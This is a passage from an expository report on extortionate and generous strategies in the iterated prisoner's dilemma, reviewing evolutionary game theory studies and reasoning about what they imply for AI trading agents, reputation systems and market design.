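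Adami and Hintze also let strategies mutate randomly between generations. Their equalizer could narrowly beat one type of forgiving cooperator, 2.125 to 2.11, when both strategies were fixed, but with mutation it evolved into that cooperator. A small change to an equalizer usually produces a strategy that no longer controls anyone's payoff, so a population of equalizers keeps producing agents that aren't equalizers.

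### Generosity with a limit

Some strategies that give way to defectors do better than extortion in large populations, even though they look easy to exploit. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 1,000 populations of 100 agents that began with extortionate strategies and could evolve only zero-determinant strategies. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. The initial agents earned nothing against each other, while the evolved populations came close to full cooperation, in which each agent received 2 per round with b = 3 and c = 1.

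They also proved which generous strategies last. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer has more than a one in N chance of replacing it in a population of N, which is the chance a newcomer with identical payoffs would have. Their χ is the inverse of the factor used here, so in this report's terms the condition is that a generous player's shortfall from full cooperation is at most (2N−1)/(N+1) times its counterparty's. This limit is about 1.97 for 100 agents and approaches 2 as the population grows.

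The generous strategy with a factor of 3, which cooperates after 40 per cent of defections, is therefore too generous to be robust. Suppose newcomers cooperate fully with their own kind but occasionally defect against generous players. For each point a newcomer loses in such a match, the generous player loses three. While newcomers are rare, they meet generous players in nearly all their matches and score lower than them overall. But if they grow by luck to more than a quarter of the population, they score higher. With a factor of 1.97, they would have to reach about a third, which is just enough to make them no more likely to take over than by pure chance. To meet this limit, a generous player that reacts only to the other's last move can cooperate after at most 28 per cent of defections.

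The proof assumes weak selection, meaning that payoff differences only slightly affect which strategies agents copy. It covers newcomers with any length of memory, which matters for software agents that can store every past trade. A longer memory might help newcomers cooperate better with each other, but the proof already allows them to earn the payoff from full cooperation, which is the most any pair can earn.

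Stewart and Plotkin then let populations evolve through all one-round strategies, as Hilbe and colleagues had done. Except in very small populations, agents spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict, and less time near extortion. Extortioners were common only in small populations.

### Why the studies disagree about win-stay, lose-shift

Hilbe and colleagues found populations playing something like win-stay, lose-shift almost all the time. Stewart and Plotkin say that win-stay, lose-shift is not robust and identify a strategy that can replace it. Both groups used b = 3 and c = 1.

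These findings are compatible because a strategy is not robust if any one newcomer has better than chance odds of replacing it, even if that newcomer almost never appears. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, newcomers were random, and few random strategies can replace win-stay, lose-shift. In Stewart and Plotkin's own simulations, selection also strongly favoured strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift.

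The strength of selection probably explains some of the rest. In a population of 100, Hilbe and colleagues simulated selection a hundred times as strong as Stewart and Plotkin did. Under strong selection, agents nearly always copy the higher earner, so a newcomer that earns a little less than everyone else while it is rare has almost no chance of spreading. It has some chance when copying is haphazard. However, Stewart and Plotkin report that some strategies can beat win-stay, lose-shift even under strong selection, particularly when agents often switch strategies at random.

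The headline numbers also measure different things. Hilbe and colleagues counted about 1.9 per cent of all possible strategies as close to win-stay, lose-shift, so a share of 98 per cent is roughly 50 times what chance would predict. Stewart and Plotkin's figure of more than 100 is also a multiple of what chance would predict, but for generous strategies, and it doesn't mean that those strategies took up most of the time. The three studies agree about extortion but disagree about which cooperative strategy replaces it.

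### Groups, memory and changing stakes

These results all come from two-player games. In some markets, many agents contribute to one shared resource, such as a pool of data or computing power. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) finds that extortion is more successful in larger groups. As groups grow from two players to three and then five, generous strategies need a larger population to become dominant. In groups of ten, generous strategies disappear and selection favours extortion at every population size from 10 to 1,000, although the extortion strategies that survive in large groups are milder. So a large population protects agents from extortion when they trade in pairs, but it may not when each interaction involves ten of them.

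Most of these studies also limit extortioners to remembering one round. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in a large collection of strategies, the best ones, which had themselves evolved, extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. A strategy that remembers only one round cannot do this. An agent that can tell weak opponents from strong ones avoids the low payoffs extortioners get against each other while still gaining from compliant agents. The paper argues that such selective extortion need not prevent cooperation among strong players, but weak players would still be extorted.

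The 2013 results also assume that the game's payoffs stay the same. According to *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), a news report on later work by Stewart and Plotkin, selfish strategies can do better in a large evolving population when the game is more flexible. Real trading partners can often change what is at stake, so the 2013 results may be too optimistic for them.

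### What counts as the population when the agents are software

None of these studies includes an AI system, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference. M is a single number in the models, but for software it could mean the number of agents running, the number of independent strategies among them, or the number of agents whose results someone compares before deciding what to copy.

The number of agents running is the right count if each agent can change its strategy separately. That might be roughly true where thousands of small businesses each write their own instructions for a trading agent and adjust them after seeing how others do. The models predict that extortion would not last in a population that large unless most of the agents were unconditional cooperators. Experiments would have to show how readily language models comply with unfair demands, but if most of them always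 gave in, the mixture with one third extortioners would be a closer guide than the threshold.

A million agents steered by five prompts are a population of 5 if we count independent strategies. In a population of that size, extortion seems safe with any factor above 4. But this threshold assumes that no agent plays itself, so it may not apply when copies of one model can often meet each other.

Suppose a market has two strategies, one that extorts with a factor of 3 and one that always cooperates. If one agent follows each strategy, the extortioner earns 2.4 and the cooperator 0.8. If 500,000 agents follow each strategy and all trade with everyone equally often, half of an extortioner's matches are with its own copies and earn nothing, so it averages 1.2. Half of a cooperator's matches are with its own copies and earn 2, so it averages 1.4. The extortioner therefore falls behind even though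 the market has only two strategies. With a factor of 9 it would lead again, by 1.29 to 1.14, but no factor would put it ahead of a win-stay, lose-shift strategy with the same number of copies.

Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations close to this case, though for a different purpose. They let each player also meet itself, with a probability of one in M. Selection then no longer favoured extortion, even in small populations, and behaviour like win-stay, lose-shift became common at every size. Having few models and many copies should therefore work against extortion, as long as the copies trade with each other and treat each other as they treat strangers. The first condition fails if one model supplies only the sellers, and the second fails if the agents recognise copies of themselves.

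A market with few independent strategies also has a weakness that doesn't show up in the payoffs, which is that it tries new strategies slowly. The simulated populations reached cooperation by trying millions of random new strategies. Five developers who each revise their agents' instructions a few times a year will try far fewer, so a market stuck in mutual defection or extortion could stay there simply because nobody has tried anything better. This comparison might be too pessimistic, because developers can reason about what to try.

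A developer can most easily go wrong on the remaining count, the size of the group within which someone compares results. For example, a developer might test four versions of a negotiating agent by having them play each other, three that extort with a factor of 9 and one that always cooperates. The cooperator averages 0.29 and each extortioner 0.86, so a developer who picks the highest earner releases an extortioner. But in a market of a thousand such extortioners, a lone cooperator would earn far more than they do.

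The same thing can happen without a small test. If a developer retrains a model on the negotiations in which it got more than its counterparty, the training set will include every match in which extortion worked and leave out every match in which two agents cooperated and earned the same. This method compares only two agents at a time, however many are trading, and an extortioner never earns less than its opponent. Selecting models by their total earnings across a broad mix of opponents would avoid this, because the poor results of matches between two extortioners would then count against them.

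Even where the models predict that extortion will disappear, they measure time in rounds of copying, not days. If each round takes a few minutes, as it could when agents adjust automatically, extortion might end before anyone notices. If a round lasts until the next model release, businesses could pay extortioners for years before the market becomes cooperative.

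## Two-sided markets and networks

Sellers that trade only with buyers never meet each other, so extortion doesn't become less profitable as it spreads among them, and the threshold of 1+χ agents doesn't apply. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a seller that extorts with a factor of χ = 3 earns 2.4 per round from each buyer that always cooperates, and it still earns 2.4 after every other seller has copied it.

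Copying the best-paid buyer doesn't end the extortion either. Cooperating is still a buyer's best reply, so buyers that copy this way all end up complying. Sellers are a bigger threat to the extortion. Once buyers cooperate unconditionally, a seller can earn 3 instead of 2.4 by always defecting. If other sellers copy it, each buyer loses 1 per round while it cooperates, so the buyers stop cooperating and nobody earns anything.

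### The Red King effect

Hilbe and colleagues simulated a contest between two populations, hosts and symbionts (smaller organisms that live with a host), and they mention buyers and sellers as another case. Each of the 80 hosts played the repeated donation game only with its own group of 25 symbionts. Everyone began as an unconditional cooperator. In both populations, members with higher payoffs reproduced more often, each newcomer replaced a random member of its own species, and small random changes to the four probabilities produced new strategies. The two runs they show differ in how fast the symbionts evolved relative to the hosts.

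When both sides evolved at the same rate, both drifted to unconditional defection. Neither could extort the other, but neither earned much.

When the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast as the hosts, they did better at first because they quickly learned to exploit hosts that always cooperated. Later the hosts adopted extortionate strategies, which made cooperation the symbionts' best reply, and the hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. An extortioner with extortion factor χ gets χ/(1+χ) of the surplus, so this share corresponds to a factor above 9. The hosts earned more than the 2 per round that mutual cooperation would have given them, while the symbionts earned close to zero.

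Biologists call this the Red King effect, after *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003), which studies how two species that benefit each other come to divide the benefits. The paper reports that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share, and that population structure adds to its advantage. The name plays on the Red Queen theory, according to which coevolution favours fast evolution.

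The reason is easier to see in a market. This table gives a seller's payoff per round before and after the buyers have found their best reply to its strategy:

| Seller's strategy | While buyers still cooperate | After buyers have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |
| Extort with a factor of 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Extort with a factor of 9 | 2.57 | 2.57 |

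If sellers revise their strategies as often as buyers do, a seller that starts defecting can collect 3 per round and attract imitators before the buyers react. If sellers revise rarely, most of what they earn between revisions comes after the buyers have adapted, so extortion looks better than defection. A seller that switches from an extortion factor of 3 to defection earns more only if buyers keep cooperating for more than 80 per cent of the time until its next revision, which is unlikely when buyers adapt 500 times as fast as sellers.

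The slow side wins because it can't easily give in to the temptation to defect, and Hilbe and colleagues write that the host benefits from being "pigheaded". The speed gap probably also affects how harsh the extortion becomes. A buyer facing an extortion factor of 9 gains only 0.29 per round by cooperating, compared with 0.8 at a factor of 3, so it may need many more attempts to discover that cooperation is worthwhile. But Hilbe and colleagues show one typical run at equal rates and one at a 500-fold gap, which isn't enough to tell how large the gap has to be before the slow side gains an advantage, or whether a 50-fold gap would lead to a milder split.

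Slowness doesn't always help, either. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) describes a model in which the advantage can shift in either direction between the faster and slower sides when a way of rewarding partners is added, or when the sides differ in payoffs or number of partners. Both differences are common in trade, where one platform may deal with thousands of customers and have much less at stake in each deal than the customer does.

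### A platform that rarely changes

Suppose an online platform uses one agent to deal with 10,000 customer agents. Its developer releases a new version twice a year, while the customer agents adjust their behaviour daily, or about 180 times per release. The first version delivers before payment and never follows up on late payers, so customer agents learn to pay late. The second version adds a surcharge and delays the next order of any customer who refuses it. Within a few weeks, the customer agents learn to pay the surcharge. A version that took the surcharge and delayed the orders anyway would briefly earn more, but its customers would stop paying long before the next release.

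This matches the model in some important ways. The platform doesn't trade with other platforms, and it can't change its policy quickly. Each customer agent adapts to its own platform, just as each group of symbionts adapted to its own host. This last feature is important because if customer agents used one policy for all platforms, a single platform that defected would hardly change how customers behaved, and it would keep most of the gain. Other platforms would then have a reason to copy it, however slowly they changed.

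How often a developer releases a new model may be a poor measure of how quickly an agent adapts. A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour from day to day if it keeps records of past deals or reads prices that are updated hourly. The relevant speed is how quickly the platform changes its response to refusal. If it drops a surcharge for any customer that holds out for a week, customer agents can learn to hold out, and infrequent model releases won't help the platform.

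Customer agents may also adapt more slowly than they appear to. If most of them run on the same model and don't learn between releases, the customer side changes only when the developer updates that model, and the gap in speed between the two sides could disappear or even reverse.

The simulated hosts found extortion by trial and error over 1,000 generations. If each generation corresponded to one release, a platform with two releases a year would need 500 years to go through as many. A real platform would have to reach extortion faster, either because a developer planned it or through some other means, such as automated training against simulated customers. Such training could recreate the speed gap if the simulated customers adapt fully before the training process scores the platform's strategy.

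Symbionts in the model also cannot leave a bad host, whereas customers can often switch platforms. Hilbe and colleagues expect their results to hold when the two sides have different payoffs, but the published runs use the same b and c for both.

### Trading with neighbours

Many agents deal with only a few regular partners. Network models represent this by linking each agent to some of the others. Agents trade only with those they are linked to, and in most models they also copy only those agents. This should make things worse for an extortioner, because the agents that see its success and copy it are the ones it was extorting.

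How much worse depends on how agents change their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc compared two rules. Under imitation, an agent tends to copy a random neighbour if that neighbour earns more. Under best-response updating, an agent picks another strategy at random and tends to switch to it if it would earn more against the agent's current neighbours. They first studied cooperators, defectors and extortioners on a square lattice (a grid on which each agent has four neighbours) or on a scale-free network, in which a few agents have very many links and most have few.

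Under imitation, extortioners died out whenever cooperation was valuable enough for cooperators to survive alongside defectors. Otherwise, the cooperators died out first, leaving extortioners and defectors that all earned zero. Which of the two took over was then random, but defectors were more likely to because they usually outnumbered extortioners by that point.

Best-response updating gave a very different result. With only cooperators and defectors on the lattice, cooperators vanished once the benefit b fell to about 12 times the cost c. When Szolnoki and Perc added extortioners with an extortion factor of 1.5, both cooperators and extortioners survived even when b was only twice c. As in a single population, extortioners can spread by chance among defectors. Once enough of them cluster, an agent among them does better by cooperating.

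Without defectors, cooperators and extortioners arranged themselves like the squares of a checkerboard, in effect forming a two-sided market. In the example with b = 3, c = 1 and a factor of 3, neither type gains by switching. An extortioner with four cooperating neighbours earns 9.6 in total and would earn 8 if it cooperated. A cooperator with four extorting neighbours earns 3.2 and would earn nothing if it extorted. Imitation can't produce this pattern, because a cooperator that earns 3.2 sees a neighbour earning 9.6, copies it and then earns nothing.

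Defectors disturb the checkerboard for the same reason that they threaten extortion between sellers and buyers. An agent in an extortioner's position could earn 12 by defecting. If it does, its neighbours start to give up on cooperation, the patch falls to zero, and extortioners reappear by chance. Slow adaptation can keep the extorting side of a market from defecting, but nothing prevents defection on these networks, so the population keeps repeating this cycle.

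A second study, *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), added two strategies, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. It used populations of 10,000 to 1,000,000 agents on a square lattice, a scale-free network and a random network where every agent has the same number of links. When agents on the lattice updated by imitation, extortion died out at every extortion factor. When b was three times c, only win-stay-lose-shift survived. When b was less than about 2.35 times c, the population settled into a cycle in which defectors displaced win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat displaced defectors, and win-stay-lose-shift displaced tit-for-tat.

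Under best-response updating, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy still took over the lattice and the random network when the ratio of b to c was high enough. At lower ratios, all five strategies survived together, as they did on the scale-free network at every ratio tested. Extortioners were much less common than in the three-strategy study, and raising the extortion factor made only a small difference.

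The payoff table in this second study appears to contain an error. It gives win-stay, lose-shift the same income as the extortioner when the two meet, but the extortioner should earn χ times as much. If the simulations used these payoffs, they were too favourable to win-stay, lose-shift. The main result under imitation probably doesn't depend on this, because extortion also failed to establish itself in the first study, which didn't include win-stay, lose-shift.

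For software agents, the difference between imitation and best-response updating may matter more than the shape of the network. A developer who copies a higher-earning competitor's prompt is imitating, while an agent that uses its own sales records to estimate what a tougher policy would earn from its current customers is closer to best-response updating. If these models are a guide, extortion has better prospects where agents optimise against their own customers, even in a population of a million. Cooperation may also last longer there, at least compared with a market where defection is the only alternative.

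### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

A strategy is unbending if an extortioner playing against it earns less the more the extortioner demands, so that the extortioner's most profitable choice is a fair split. Unbending strategies can also earn less against an extortioner than an unconditional cooperator does. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied one such strategy on a network, the PSO Gambler, which researchers had earlier tuned by machine learning.

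The Gambler always cooperates after mutual cooperation. If the other player defects against it, it cooperates again with a probability of 0.52. Once it has stopped, it starts again only after a round in which both players defected, and then with a probability of just 0.12. An extortioner has to withhold cooperation regularly to keep up its ratio, and each time it risks a long period of mutual defection. With the payoffs Chen and colleagues use (5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Press and Dyson), their formulas give the extortioner these earnings per round:

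| Extortion factor | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against the Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| None (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 1.88 |
| No upper limit | 4.33 | 1.82 |

The extortioner still earns more than the Gambler in every match. At an extortion factor of 4, the Gambler gets 1.22, less than the 1.71 an unconditional cooperator would get. An owner who cares only about immediate earnings therefore has no reason to choose the Gambler against an extortioner that will never change. Choosing the Gambler makes more sense if the extortioner can change, or if strategies spread by copying.

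Chen and colleagues put unconditional cooperators, extortioners and Gamblers on a square lattice of 100 agents. At each step, one random agent dropped out and its neighbours competed to fill the gap, with neighbours that had higher payoffs slightly more likely to succeed. New strategies appeared so rarely that a single strategy usually filled the whole lattice. When the extortion factor is 4, the population plays the Gambler strategy 39 per cent of the time, unconditional cooperation 36 per cent and extortion 25 per cent, according to their formulas. Without the Gambler, extortion's share would be 44 per cent. Even with no upper limit on the extortion factor, extortion stays at 28 per cent with the Gambler present, compared with 50 per cent without it.

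These comparisons overstate the Gambler's effect, because adding almost any third strategy would reduce the time spent on extortion. If the third strategy were a second copy of unconditional cooperation, the same formulas would give a drop from 44 to 28 per cent at a factor of 4. The Gambler's resistance accounts for only the further drop to 25 per cent.

The effect may be small partly because of the model's settings. Chen and colleagues assume weak selection, which makes the mathematics tractable. They expect that under stronger selection, the strategies would coexist for so long that their formulas would no longer apply. The model also leaves out defectors and win-stay, lose-shift. It shows that agents can limit extortion without identifying extortioners or leaving them, but it is weak evidence about how much difference this would make in a market.

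### Agents that recognise their own kind

An extortioner in a mixed population could avoid its main weakness if it could recognise other extortioners, cooperate with them and extort everyone else. Adami and Hintze analysed agents that carry a tag, a visible mark that identifies their strategy. The tagged agents cooperate with each other, and against outsiders they play the equalizer from Adami and Hintze's earlier simulations.

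Without tags, this equalizer loses to unconditional defectors, but with tags it takes over if it starts with more than 20 per cent of the population. If its rivals can also recognise their own kind, cooperate among themselves and defect against tagged agents, the equalizer must start with more than 69 per cent to take over.

The same calculation works for extortion. With b = 3, c = 1 and a factor of 3, a tagged extortioner earns 2 from its own kind and the usual extortionate share from everyone else. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, it takes over under these conditions:

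| Rival strategy | Share the tagged extortioners need |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | Any |
| Unconditional defectors | Any |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | More than 39 per cent |
| Agents that cooperate only with their own kind | More than 50 per cent |

Ordinary extortioners do much worse. They stop spreading among cooperators once they make up one third of the population, and they die out against win-stay, lose-shift.

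Agents could use a shared model or vendor label as a tag to recognise each other. If 45 per cent of the agents in a market ran on one vendor's model, extorted outsiders and cooperated with each other, they would average 1.41 per round, compared with 1.24 for win-stay, lose-shift agents. A biological mutant starts as a single organism and would need luck to approach the 39 per cent share above which this strategy earns more, but a popular model could exceed that share on the day its vendor releases an update.

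However, a label identifies an agent's model, not its strategy. Two agents that run on the same model may work for a buyer and a seller with opposed interests and have different instructions. If one cooperates because of the label and the other extorts it anyway, the label has only made the first agent easier to exploit. The label would work as a tag only if the model itself produced the shared behaviour or the vendor could enforce it.

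Outsiders who know that a certain vendor's agents extort them can also use the label to refuse cooperation with those agents, while still cooperating with one another. This raises the required share of extortioners to more than half. Outsiders can also fake the label. Adami and Hintze expect any advantage from tags to be short-lived, because exploited agents would imitate the tag and its users would have to agree on a new one. A vendor could make faking harder by cryptographically signing its agents' messages, but anyone who can buy access to the model could still get a genuine label.

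Agents might not need labels if they could recognise each other by how they play. Adami and Hintze point out that this takes more than one round of memory, since an agent has to test its opponent with a sequence of moves and check the replies. Copies of one language model might be good at this, because they share habits of wording and reasoning that other models don't. But other agents could mimic such signals to get the cooperation meant for insiders while quietly exploiting them.

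Sellers that never trade with each other gain nothing from recognising each other by a shared label. The label matters if their vendor also supplies some of the buyers. A cooperating buyer would earn 2 per round from labelled sellers if it had the label and 0.8 if it didn't, so buyers would have a strong reason to switch to that vendor. If they all switched, every trade would be cooperative, but a new agent without the label would still be extorted in every deal.

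## Leaving a partner and sharing reputations

In the models so far, an agent that meets an extortioner has to keep playing against it. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, a study of how people treat partners who could go elsewhere, notes that early models of reciprocity favoured strategies such as tit-for-tat because players could punish a bad partner but not leave. Agents that can leave are harder to extort, but a cheat can also leave before anyone punishes it.

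### When players can walk away

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, asked whether the option to leave can sustain cooperation without any retaliation. Their players either always cooperate or always defect, and each has a rule for whether to stay after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. Any player that loses its partner gets a random new one. In simulations with 400 players, cooperation almost vanished when players lived for fewer than 8 rounds on average but became common when they lived for more than 30.

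One run began with cooperators who never left a partner. Defectors spread quickly by exploiting them, then ran short of victims as these cooperators died out. Cooperators who left any partner that defected could then take over, because they avoided being exploited for long and stayed with each other. Some defectors survived by repeatedly moving to new partners.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, let players retaliate as well as leave. New partners know nothing about each other's past, so a population whose members all cooperate from the first round can't last. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, its members earn 2 per round, but a cheat who defects once against each partner and then leaves can earn 3 in every round.

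One solution is to begin every relationship with a round of mutual defection. Suppose relationships last five rounds on average unless somebody leaves. Players who defect in the first round and then cooperate average 1.6 per round. A cheat gets nothing in the first round and 3 in the second, if the relationship lasts that long, and then its partner leaves, so it averages 1.33. Cheats therefore do worse than honest players, but honest players lose a fifth of what they could have got by cooperating from the start.

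Even with this drawback, average cooperation was 42 per cent higher in simulations where players had the option to leave. The figure depends on the range of payoffs and relationship lengths that Graser and colleagues chose, but in every case they tested, cooperation was at least as high when players could leave. Cooperators stay together while defectors keep returning to the pool of single players, so defectors mostly meet each other. Leaving also did better than retaliating unless nearly everyone was a defector, when staying was better than risking another bad partner.

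Leaving has a disadvantage when defectors are rare. It frees the defector to exploit someone else, while staying and retaliating would keep the defector occupied.

Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, found that the option to end a relationship helps cooperation if the payoff from having no partner is neither too high nor too low. If it is very low, a threat to leave is hard to believe, and if it is very high, losing a partner is no punishment. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020), some players take a small payoff instead of risking exploitation, and cooperation flourishes once the model adds repeated play or reputation.

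### How much an extortioner can take

The cheats in these models simply defect. Deciding whether to leave an extortioner is harder, because the victim still gains something from the relationship.

A purchaser that can't leave the late-delivering seller will pay its $50 premium, or anything up to the $80 a day that a late delivery costs. Now suppose the purchaser can switch sellers, but has to spend $1,000 on testing the new seller's parts each time. It needs the parts for another 200 days, and a share q of the available sellers charge the same premium. If the purchaser keeps switching until it finds a fair seller, it will need 1/(1−q) attempts on average. Leaving pays if

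daily premium × 200 > $1,000/(1−q).

| Share of available sellers that extort | Highest premium the purchaser will pay |
|---|---|
| None | $5 a day |
| Half | $10 a day |
| Four in five | $25 a day |
| Nine in ten | $50 a day |
| Nineteen in twenty | $80 a day (above this, late deliveries are cheaper) |

The first row is the limit for a lone extortioner among fair sellers. The $50 premium lasts only if about nine in ten of the other sellers charge it too.

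These figures are for a purchaser that recognises an extortioner immediately. A seller that never announces its threat takes longer to identify. If the purchaser needs five late deliveries to identify an extortioner, each unlucky switch costs it another $400, and the limit when half the sellers extort rises from $10 to $12.

Extortioners in a single population hurt each other as they spread, but here each new extortioner helps the others, because their customers have fewer places to go. If all sellers charge $50, one can raise its premium to $55 without losing customers, since saving $5 a day for 200 days only just covers the cost of switching. If the others follow, the premium can gradually rise to $80. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) makes a similar point about defectors: when cooperators are scarce, looking for them takes so much effort that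 players settle for a few poor relationships.

A customer deciding whether to leave its seller also has to consider the share of extortioners among sellers looking for customers, which is probably higher than their share of the whole market. Suppose each seller serves one customer at a time. A fifth of sellers are extortioners who lose each customer after 5 days, and the rest are fair and keep each customer for 100. About 83 per cent of the sellers who become available on any day are then extortioners. A customer facing those odds will pay up to $30 a day, but would pay only $6.25 if it could choose at random from all sellers. The greediest sellers therefore make it easier for more moderate ones to extort.

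### Sharing records

A buyer that could see how sellers had treated other customers would avoid most of these bad matches. *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024) notes that models of partner choice typically assume that agents can see the past decisions of the whole population and can choose any partner without its consent.

Shared records also make extortion expensive for the seller. Suppose it earns $20 a day from each of 100 customers and charges one of them the $50 premium. If news of this drives away three others, the seller loses $60 a day, which is more than the premium brings in. Extortion can therefore be unprofitable even if the victim pays and stays.

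This works only if the reports are accurate. A late delivery can have an innocent explanation, and the purchaser may be the only one who knows that it came after a refusal to pay. Purchasers who pooled their order histories would find the pattern sooner than any of them could alone, but they might not want to show competitors what they buy.

Records also have to distinguish justified punishment from abuse. One buyer may withhold payment because the goods never arrived, while another does so to force a discount. If the record lists both only as "paid late", agents that stand up to extortioners will get a bad reputation and may stop doing so. A fuller record would include what the other side did first, but agents would then have to interpret more information correctly.

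Some evidence suggests that language models use reputations badly. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, reputation was much less effective than repeated play with the same partner, and adding information about a partner's past interactions made cooperation slightly less likely. The models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. If trading agents behaved this way, a seller with a good record could get less business than one with no record.

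Other researchers have built systems in which language-model agents assess one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses gossip between self-interested agents, and *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) proposes using reputation to stop cooperation from collapsing in groups of agents.

Good results in such games would be weak evidence of how deployed agents would behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that current models respond strongly to how a game is worded, have probably seen the classic games in training, and may cooperate only because they are poor strategists. It recommends testing specific properties instead, including whether an agent expects its reputation to matter, how well it judges whom to trust, and whether it punishes those who mistreat others.

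### Cheap new identities

A bad record hurts an agent only while it keeps the same identity. If new identities are free, an extortioner can take one whenever reports about it spread, and other agents can't tell honest newcomers from extortioners who have done this. The market then returns to the situation Graser and colleagues studied, where nobody can safely trust a stranger.

Suppose an extortioner collects $50 a day for ten days before its record drives customers away. It makes $500 with each identity, so an entry fee above $500 would make the scheme unprofitable. An honest seller that stays for 200 days would pay the fee only once, or about $2.50 a day. A trial period with small orders could have a similar effect, though it would also slow down honest newcomers.

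*The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) describes how a journalist uncovered a network of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of anyone who complained. The journalist argued that Airbnb was likely to attract such hosts because users could easily open several accounts. Barron and Guo expect organisations with a restricted and stable membership to have less of this problem.

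A company can start a new software agent in minutes, so a record attached to a single agent is easy to discard. Attaching the record to the underlying model would penalise all of the model's business users for instructions that one of them wrote. A record attached to the company that runs the agent would be harder to escape, provided the company can't avoid it by setting up a new subsidiary.

### Extortion by false report

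The Airbnb hosts used the review system to extort their guests. The most serious objection to relying on reputation is that it can be used this way, since the more a bad report hurts an agent, the more that agent will give up to avoid one.

Barron and Guo study the problem with a model of a long-lived "principal" who deals once with each of a series of "agents". In the running example, the principal would be a purchaser and the agents would be sellers. Each deal has three steps:

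1. The seller chooses how much effort to make and tells the purchaser what it will report for each amount the purchaser might pay.
2. The purchaser sees the seller's effort and hears the threat, then decides how much to pay.
3. The seller publishes the report it promised. Later sellers see only the report.

Suppose good work is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4, and the usual price is $5. If sellers report honestly, the buyer has a reason to pay, because later sellers won't work for a buyer that cheats.

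But a seller could do no work and threaten to report the purchaser for non-payment unless the purchaser gives it $4.99. The purchaser would have paid $5 to avoid the same report, so it pays. The seller makes $4.99 instead of the $1 it would have made by working. Every other seller can do the same, so none of them works. Once the purchaser expects no good work from anyone, it has nothing to lose from a bad report, so it stops paying too.

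Barron and Guo prove that this is the only equilibrium in their model, however much the purchaser values future trade. They define a seller's leverage as the harshest punishment it can trigger. A seller can demand almost any payment up to its leverage, so it has no reason to work hard unless hard work increases that leverage.

Letting the purchaser reply in public doesn't help, as Barron and Guo's 2019 draft of *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* explains. If an accusation of extortion reduced the penalty for non-payment, the purchaser would accuse every seller, including those it had cheated.

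Complete collapse depends on every seller being willing to carry out its threat. Sellers in the model lose nothing by doing so, because reports are free and they never meet the purchaser again. The draft shows that even a slight preference for keeping their word would be enough. (A reputation for carrying out threats, known only to the victims, would also help an extortioner.)

The published paper also considers a market where only some sellers extort. With the numbers above, a purchaser gains $5 from an honest seller and loses about $5 to an extortioner. If 30 per cent of sellers extort, the purchaser gains about $2 per deal on average, and if half do, it gains nothing. As more sellers extort, the purchaser's future trade is worth less, so it has less reason to pay even the honest ones. A market can limit what extortioners take by making bad reports less damaging, but then honest sellers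 can't count on as high a price, so they do less work.

Real markets have had milder versions of the problem. In eBay's early years, buyers and sellers could review each other, and some sellers threatened to retaliate against buyers who complained. Barron and Guo cite research by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) showing that these threats reduced sellers' effort and buyers' satisfaction. Etsy and TripAdvisor now forbid extortion through reviews, but they have little control over threats made outside their messaging systems.

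### What would make false reports less useful

A market could inspect each seller's work and ignore complaints from sellers whose work was bad. The 2019 draft proves that perfect inspection eliminates extortion, because a seller that has done nothing then has no leverage.

Imperfect inspections still help, but they can be expensive for the purchaser. Suppose an inspection passes 90 per cent of good work and 20 per cent of bad work. Good work is then worthwhile for the seller only if a valid complaint from the seller costs the purchaser at least $5.71. At that level, a seller that does the work can demand $5.14 (90 per cent of $5.71), and one that doesn't can demand $1.14. The $4 difference just covers the cost of the work. If the inspection passed half of all bad work, a complaint would have to cost at least $10, and a seller that did the work could demand $9 of the $10 its work is worth.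 Sellers therefore tend to prefer lax inspections, while the purchaser is tempted to fake evidence of bad work, so neither side should control the result.

Checking whether the purchaser paid is much less useful, because a payment record doesn't show whether the seller deserved the money. The draft found that perfect payment records could restore cooperation, but only if the purchaser was exactly indifferent between paying and not paying. The published paper concludes that imperfect records usually don't help, and that when they do, the market must occasionally punish purchasers who did nothing wrong. This is inconvenient for automated markets, where payments are logged exactly but the quality of the work may be hard to measure.

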